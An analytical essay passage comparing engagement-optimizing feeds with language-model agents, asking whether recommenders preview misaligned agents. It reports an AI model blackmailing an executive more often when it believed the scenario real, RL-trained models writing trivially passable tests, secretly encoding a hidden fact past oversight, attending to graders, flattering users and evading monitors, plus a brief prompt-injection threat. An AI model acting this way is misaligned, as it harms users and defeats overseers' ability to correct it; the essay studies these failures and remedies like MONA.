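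Proxies may also lead to blackmail indirectly. RL that rewards finishing tasks may teach a model to treat whatever is in its way as something to remove, and the Anthropic study of cheating showed that habits learned in coding can spread to quite different situations. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This difference is consistent with reward-seeking, in which a model behaves well when it expects a grader, but also with a model that continues stories and treats tests as calling for a different ending.

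Researchers could test these explanations by running the same scenario on versions of one model from successive stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with promises. If the model already blackmails before RL, imitation is the better explanation. If blackmail becomes common only during RL, and changes with the reward, a proxy is probably involved. Without such a comparison, the blackmail experiments count against the view that all agentic misalignment comes from optimizing a proxy.

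### Leaving out part of the reward

If proxies cause some of the harm from both recommenders and language models, a remedy that works for one might work for the other. Researchers have proposed closely related remedies for the two, both of which stop a system from getting credit for certain consequences of its actions.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective for recommenders. The designers first mark part of the world as delicate, meaning the system shouldn't use it as a means to an end. A user's political opinions might be an example. The system then gets credit for its actions' effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

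The recommender described earlier could show ten cat videos for an expected 5 clicks, or start with an angry political video and change the user's tastes for an expected 6.7. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the later clicks as if the user's tastes had stayed the same. Political videos would then still get a click only 40 per cent of the time. The best plan that starts with one continues with nine cat videos and gets an expected 0.4 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.9 clicks, so showing only cat videos scores slightly higher.

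The paper shows that a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. In the example, training this way loses the platform 1.7 of its 6.7 clicks, about a quarter. The system may still change people's opinions by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is hard to disturb this way. Feeds may not meet this condition, because Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender also shifted its users' tastes.

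Designers also need a causal model that can predict what people would have clicked on if their opinions hadn't changed. Williams and colleagues doubt that this or any similar proposal is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

For language models, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary RL gives each step credit for the rewards that come later, MONA uses a judgement made in advance:

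r₀ + a₀

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and a₀ is an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks for the future. Because this rating accounts for the future, training doesn't have to reward the model for what actually happens later.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if the program passed them. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that almost anything would pass. With MONA, the tests earned only the overseer's rating and no credit for the program's later success, so the model had no incentive to make them easy and kept writing proper tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without revealing a sensitive fact about the applicant, and then decide on the loan. Ordinary RL taught it to secretly encode the fact in the summary for use in the decision, while MONA did not.

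In these experiments, agents trained with ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward but did worse at what the designers wanted. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating without requiring the overseer to recognize it. But it doesn't prevent cheating that earns reward in a single step, so it wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users for an immediate thumbs-up, or Williams and colleagues' model from lying about a booking in its next message.

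Penalizing single-step cheating when a monitor spots it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a separate set of parameters that they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this method also removed some cheating that the monitors hadn't detected.

MONA's main drawback is that it limits capability, because the model has trouble learning any long-term strategy that its overseer doesn't already understand. Suppose a coding agent tries an odd first step that leads, twenty steps later, to a much better program. Ordinary RL would reinforce that step, but MONA would do so only if the overseer could see at the time why it was a good idea. A developer could also bring back the incentive that MONA removes by training several models with it and keeping whichever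 finishes the most long tasks. This again selects for later results, much as population-based training did with Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners.

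## Are recommenders a preview of misaligned agents or a counterexample?

Some of what goes wrong with language-model agents has the same cause as what goes wrong with feeds, and some of it, such as blackmail, probably doesn't. This leaves room for both readings of the comparison, though people seldom spell out either one as an argument. The preview reading goes roughly like this:

1. Engagement recommenders harm people because a process optimizes a proxy for what people want.
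2. Developers also create advanced AI agents by optimizing proxies.
3. A system that gets better at optimizing a flawed proxy does more harm of the same kind.
4. Recommenders therefore show in weak form what misaligned agents will do.

The counterexample reading can start from the same premise:

1. Engagement recommenders harm people because a process optimizes a proxy for what people want.
2. Recommenders have very little agency.
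3. AI can therefore do widespread harm with very little agency.
4. Agency therefore brings no distinctive risk.

Both readings assume that recommenders are harmful, so better evidence of harm wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The preview reading depends heavily on the claim that systems will keep causing the same kind of harm as they improve. The counterexample reading assumes that agency adds no risk of its own, which doesn't follow from the claim that harm doesn't require agency.

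### What could researchers learn from fixing feeds?

Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that making recommenders serve their users better would also help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. This is a practical argument for a modest version of the view that recommenders are a preview of misaligned agents.

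They think the two jobs share several technical problems. One is withstanding attack, since intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to trick the rankers at companies like Facebook and Google, with far more resources than the companies' internal testers have. Researchers in both fields also need to infer people's values from their writing, get more out of a limited supply of careful human feedback, and build systems that can explain their choices and ask users what they meant. They also need to find out how people's biases and limited self-knowledge affect their feedback.

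Feeds already have billions of users, so researchers can quickly find out which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving the recommender problem would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the AGI problem. They multiply this by an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent, which gives a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Vendrov notes very low confidence in these numbers, and both can imagine the true overlap between the two problems being as low as 0.1 per cent or as high as 90 per cent.

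Most of the shared problems are about finding out what people want. Progress on them would help with any system whose objective leaves something out, whether it ranks posts or writes code. It would help much less with an agent that knows what its developers want and does something else. The overlap therefore supports seeing recommenders as a preview of one part of the alignment problem, which is roughly what a guess of 1 to 10 per cent implies.

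Vendrov and Nixon also point out that this preview could mislead people. If companies fix their feeds and the public comes to see AI as helpful and trustworthy, people may hand over more decisions to AI, even though the methods that worked on feeds might stop working above some level of capability. Success with recommenders could then increase the overall risk.

### Doubts about the harm

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed some widely read arguments that recommenders are addictive or trap people in filter bubbles, and found them unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems seem to predate recommenders. He was also wary of deferring to people who had studied the subject in depth, because he suspected that bad arguments had drawn them to it. He concluded that nobody seemed to know whether recommenders were harmful.

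Another commenter pointed out that social media companies have a strong incentive to train RL systems that keep people on their platforms for as long as possible. Shah thought this justified considering the hypothesis but not believing it, and the data he had seen didn't favour it.

In a note added to their article in October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon accepted Shah's point that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. This seems right, because researchers can practise on a system that serves people imperfectly even if those people are better off with it than without it. But Russell's use of social media as a warning needs stronger evidence of harm, because a warning example has to have gone wrong.

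The evidence has improved since 2021. Gauthier and colleagues found in an experiment that switching on X's algorithm changed some people's political opinions, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. Neither effect is close in scale to the collapse of the European Union, but one clear case of proxy optimization doing some harm is enough to support the view that recommenders are a preview of misaligned agents.

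Shah's doubts about the evidence also weaken the hope of learning quickly from feeds. He argued that if it isn't clear what is wrong with a recommender, it is hard to know whether a change makes it better or worse. A platform can find out within a week whether a change increases clicks, but it takes much longer to find out whether the change improved anyone's life.

### Planning in new situations

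Shah also objects that the core difficulty of alignment is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in unfamiliar situations, which he thinks recommenders don't do. He therefore expects few lessons from them and would rather people worked on AI alignment directly.

Suppose a video app introduces live group calls. A ranker can't learn much about how people respond to invitations to these calls until some users have received one. A language-model agent told to increase viewing time could read the announcement, guess that calls would keep teenagers up late, and start organizing some that evening. Studying the ranker would not have prepared anyone for the agent to do this.

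Vendrov replied that recommenders trained with RL can carry out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective, and that they constantly meet new situations because the world keeps changing. Shah asked how Vendrov knew. Most RL systems Shah knew of seemed to repeat what had worked in the past. He thought only the largest projects might be exceptions, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go.

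The deployed recommenders described earlier fit Shah's account better than Vendrov's. Kuaishou's retention system optimizes over many visits, but its published results show only that people came back sooner and don't show that the system found a new strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarized users unlike any it had trained on, but it had only three sources to choose from.

Language-model agents, however, now do what Shah described. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not repeating a recorded sequence of actions that had earned a reward there before. So his objection doesn't refute the view that recommenders are a preview of misaligned agents, but it narrows that view a lot. We can learn from a feed what happens when an objective leaves something out, but not what a system will do once it understands its situation and can look for its own way around an obstacle.

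### Getting what you can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, makes a broader argument for the preview reading. Its examples are companies, investors, police forces and legislatures rather than feeds, but the mechanism is also proxy optimization.

To convince Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't help much if you want to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly tell whether you succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a vast number of strategies.

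In Christiano's story, people at first notice when a proxy is failing, improve it and ban the worst abuses. Later, the system becomes too complex for people to correct by reasoning about it, so they correct it by trial and error, which again selects for something easy to measure. Eventually the systems pursuing these simple goals work against attempts at major reform. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are getting richer and can't agree on what the problem is.

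The history of feeds matches the beginning of this story quite well, since YouTube and Facebook both changed proxies that were visibly failing. There may also be small signs of the next stage. If a platform tests ten ways of reducing ragebait and keeps the one that loses the fewest users, it is using a proxy to choose the correction too. But people at these companies could still understand what was wrong and change it, so feeds are weak evidence about whether correction will eventually fail.

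The second half of the essay describes a danger with no real counterpart in feeds. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more influence. Rewarding systems for seeming nice would only make seeming nice the best strategy for such a policy. To behave this way, a system has to understand that people are judging it and that their judgement affects what it can do later. A feed ranker doesn't understand this, but the late version of o3 clearly acted on what it believed about its grader.

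Christiano doesn't see a sharp distinction between a proxy that breaks down and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. This favours the view that recommenders are a preview of misaligned agents, since the first kind of failure could gradually become the second. But he doesn't consider a news feed a good example of AI steering the world. In a later discussion, he said that Facebook's feed steers the future towards political polarization in about the same sense that a toaster steers it towards more toast.

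His reason was that polarization is an accidental effect of the feed, so he wouldn't expect the feed to get better at causing it as the technology improves. He thought A/B testing was much closer to real steering, because a company that ran its tests on more users over longer periods would get better at bringing about whatever it was selecting for.

Comparing feeds to a toaster may understate the harm from feeds. If angry posts reliably attract replies, a better predictor of replies will find more of them, so the accidental harm can grow as the technology improves. But it will grow only while anger keeps attracting replies. A system that aimed at polarization would look for another method when anger stopped working.

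### Would a simple metric be enough?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether systems like feeds could cause the kind of catastrophe Christiano's essay predicts, in which companies capture regulators and commit extortion, and police forces hide their failures from the public. Ngo asked how anyone could train a narrow system to do these things. A system learning extortion by trial and error would need feedback on whether a threat led to an arrest several months later. A system that concealed police failures would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and whistleblowers.

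He concluded that pursuing a simple measure to such extremes, against clever human opposition, would require reasoning roughly as general and powerful as a person's. But developers could probably train such a capable system to pursue vaguer goals too, since people can follow a loosely worded instruction after seeing very few examples. If the system instead learned the wrong goal and deceived its developers, that would be the familiar problem of a misaligned agent, not a separate danger from simple metrics.

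If Ngo is right, both readings are weaker. The harm from a narrow system would have a ceiling, so feeds couldn't preview the worst outcomes. The most serious harm would also require something like agency, which the counterexample reading denies. Marklund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that catastrophe requires extraordinary competence under their conditions.

Ngo made an exception for manipulation because large numbers of people can provide feedback on attempts to influence them, influencing one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. Feeds have all of these advantages, so they may be unusually good at doing harm without general reasoning. This makes them a poor guide to what narrow systems could do elsewhere, such as in running a police force. Ngo still expected addictive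 feeds to cause a large public health problem rather than a catastrophe, because people would learn about the danger and install tools to block the feeds.

Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from agents. He said the systems in the first half of his essay also have a detailed understanding of the world and of what they are doing, even though people choose them by trial and error. Ngo then added a note to his article saying that he had apparently misread Christiano's argument and no longer fully endorsed that part of the article.

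So Ngo's objection doesn't refute Christiano, but it does apply to anyone who thinks systems as limited as today's feeds could gradually take control of society. The correction also weakens the essay's support for the counterexample reading. Christiano was describing capable systems that pursue measurable goals, though readers may take the first half of the essay for a story about harm without agency.

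### Harm without agency

Chan and colleagues offer the best support for the counterexample reading. They define a delayed harm as one whose cause has no immediate impact, and point out that even low-stakes decisions by a system can add up to lasting damage. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also grant that many of the suspected harms of social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods.

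This shows that diffuse, delayed harm doesn't require long-term planning, but planning may still matter. Houses often burn down without an arsonist, yet fire investigators are right to treat arsonists as a separate problem, because an arsonist can wait until the family is away and disable the smoke alarm first.

Chan and colleagues don't draw the stronger conclusion either. They say recommenders trained with long-horizon RL are an additional reason for concern, because such systems have an incentive to change their users. This is consistent with Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which the long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes more than the myopic one did.

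More agentic systems can also search a wider range of methods. If engineers specify a goal but not how to reach it, the system may find a method they would never have thought of. To explain why companies will want such systems, Chan and colleagues cite move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to people watching. But a harmful method could be just as surprising.

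The claim that recommenders have little agency isn't quite true either. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a powerful optimization method, the simplex algorithm, once used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer's menu listed. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

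Dantzig's diet program strongly optimized a flawed proxy and recommended vinegar, but it couldn't act on the recommendation. A feed serves its choices before anyone can check them, so it rates high on directness of impact, one of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency. Feeds are therefore a counterexample to the claim that harm requires planning, but they don't show that a system with no agency can cause harm.

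The harm from agents may also be distributed differently, which affects how easily people can detect it. In an invented example, a feed leaves people worse off by the equivalent of 10 cents on each of 10 million visits, while an agent does 100,000 jobs and one in 10,000 goes so badly that it costs someone $100,000. The total loss is $1 million in both cases. Any sample of visits to the feed will include the loss, although researchers may find such a small loss hard to measure. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the agent's jobs at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

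### Could more capable agents do less harm?

The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato chip example could ask the host to take the bowl away. Until language models came along, software couldn't do much with a request like "show me less politics, unless it affects my town", which is partly why engagement feeds rely on behaviour.

Vendrov and Nixon had already imagined a recommender that people could tell about their long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the…* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing engagement feeds with language-model agents that work for the user. Such an agent would keep a written description of what the user wants, which the user could read and correct. It would search blogs, news sites and several social networks, and keep track of what it had already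 shown. The user could ask why a post had appeared and tell the agent not to show similar posts.

This would change the proxy from what people click on to what they say they want. Lazar and colleagues think the stated wish is often a better guide, because many people complain about online outrage but still click on it. They compare training such an agent to training a human assistant, who can act on an instruction without first watching the user scroll for months.

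If they are right, the proposed agent could do less of the harm that feeds do, even though it would plan more than a feed ranker and have much more freedom in how it did its job. This would count against the preview reading's assumption that more capable systems make the same harm worse. It would also support Ngo's view that more general systems can pursue vaguer and better goals.

Lazar and colleagues present a research proposal and don't test it. They cite work in which written preference profiles performed about as well as a standard recommendation method. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people are better off with a recommender that uses such profiles. Lazar and colleagues say that the only decisive test is to build complete systems and evaluate them.

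Lazar and colleagues also discuss several objections. Most people may not want the work of instructing an agent, and few users touch the controls that platforms already offer. They offer no easy solution beyond better design. An attacker could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, to take control of an agent that has a detailed record of what its user cares about. They consider this a serious threat but not clearly worse than the current situation. Still, a hijacked agent can act on its user's behalf, whereas a hijacked feed can only show that person bad posts.

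People may also ask for things that make matters worse. Shah imagined users who think of one bad thing their political opponents do and search for more examples, without meaning to mislead themselves. Polarization could then rise much more than it did with the old feed. Lazar and colleagues think fears of filter bubbles are probably exaggerated, and suggest that users could ask their agents for diversity. Milli and colleagues' experiment is a reason for some caution, because ranking by stated preferences removed hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other.

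The proposal also assumes that the agent has learned to follow its user's wishes. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether training would teach this. A developer who rewards a model for following instructions may get a model that follows them, or one that does whatever the person giving them would rate highly. The two models behave alike until they find an action that the person would rate highly only by mistake.

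Ngo thought the first outcome was more natural, because a model deals with instructions from the beginning and may not have a concept of reward until later. Christiano pointed out that following instructions would sometimes score lower in training. Højmark and colleagues' results give Christiano some support, since the later version of o3 attended much more to its supposed grader. GPT-4o's flattery shows that training on approval can teach a model to flatter. An agent of this second kind would keep people pleased, much as a recommender feed keeps them clicking.

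In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that a world with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to improve alignment further and to undo things like Facebook's maximization of clicks. If people had lost the power to do that, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. On this view, feed-like problems with powerful AI are unlikely to last long, so feeds preview only a brief stage.

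Capable language models don't seem to have brought a quick reversal in their first few years. Kuaishou built a recommender that works much like a language model and used it to increase the time people spend in its app. The company had no obvious reason to reduce that time. Lazar and colleagues want people to be able to run their own agents because they expect large platforms to adopt language models in ways that preserve their existing business.

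### Where the readings make different predictions

The two readings lead to different expectations about several things that researchers could observe.

| Observation | Preview reading | Counterexample reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems raise the same proxy by the same amount, but one plans more | The planner does more harm | Both do about the same harm |
| A platform compares a long-horizon feed with a myopic one | The long-horizon feed gives up clicks to change its users | The two affect users in much the same way |
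| Developers try a remedy that worked on feeds on more and more capable agents | It helps, but less as the agents improve | It helps about equally at every level |
| Agents that follow stated wishes replace feeds | Old harms return as the agents learn to please or influence people | Harm depends on how good the new proxy is, not on how much the agents plan |

The first comparison has to hold the proxy score constant, because a system that plans more will often optimize its proxy better and may do more harm for that reason alone. Suppose a ranker and an agent each increase replies on a platform by 10 per cent. The ranker shows users more arguments, while the agent does that and also messages people's friends to draw them in. If users in both groups are equally unhappy afterwards, that favours the counterexample reading. If the agent's users are unhappier, agency has added harm that the increase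 in replies doesn't explain.

A platform could also test Christiano's comparison with the toaster by keeping its scoring formula fixed, replacing a weak prediction network with stronger ones, and measuring hostility in the feed each time. If hostility rose steadily with accuracy, the preview reading's claim that more capable optimizers do more harm would hold for at least one real system. If hostility levelled off, the harm would look more like a fixed side effect.

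Some results would count against both readings. A feed does nothing to stop its operator from changing the measure it is meant to maximize, or from replacing it after announcing plans to do so. When X changes the weight on replies, for example, the ranking changes with it. If agents with similar training objectives hid their behaviour from the operator or tried to block such changes, agency would have introduced a separate danger that could not have been foreseen from feeds. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are a possible example, although nobody has traced the blackmail to a proxy in training. Researchers could look for clearer cases by training agents on a measure known to be flawed, correcting it partway through, and checking whether more capable agents are harder to correct.
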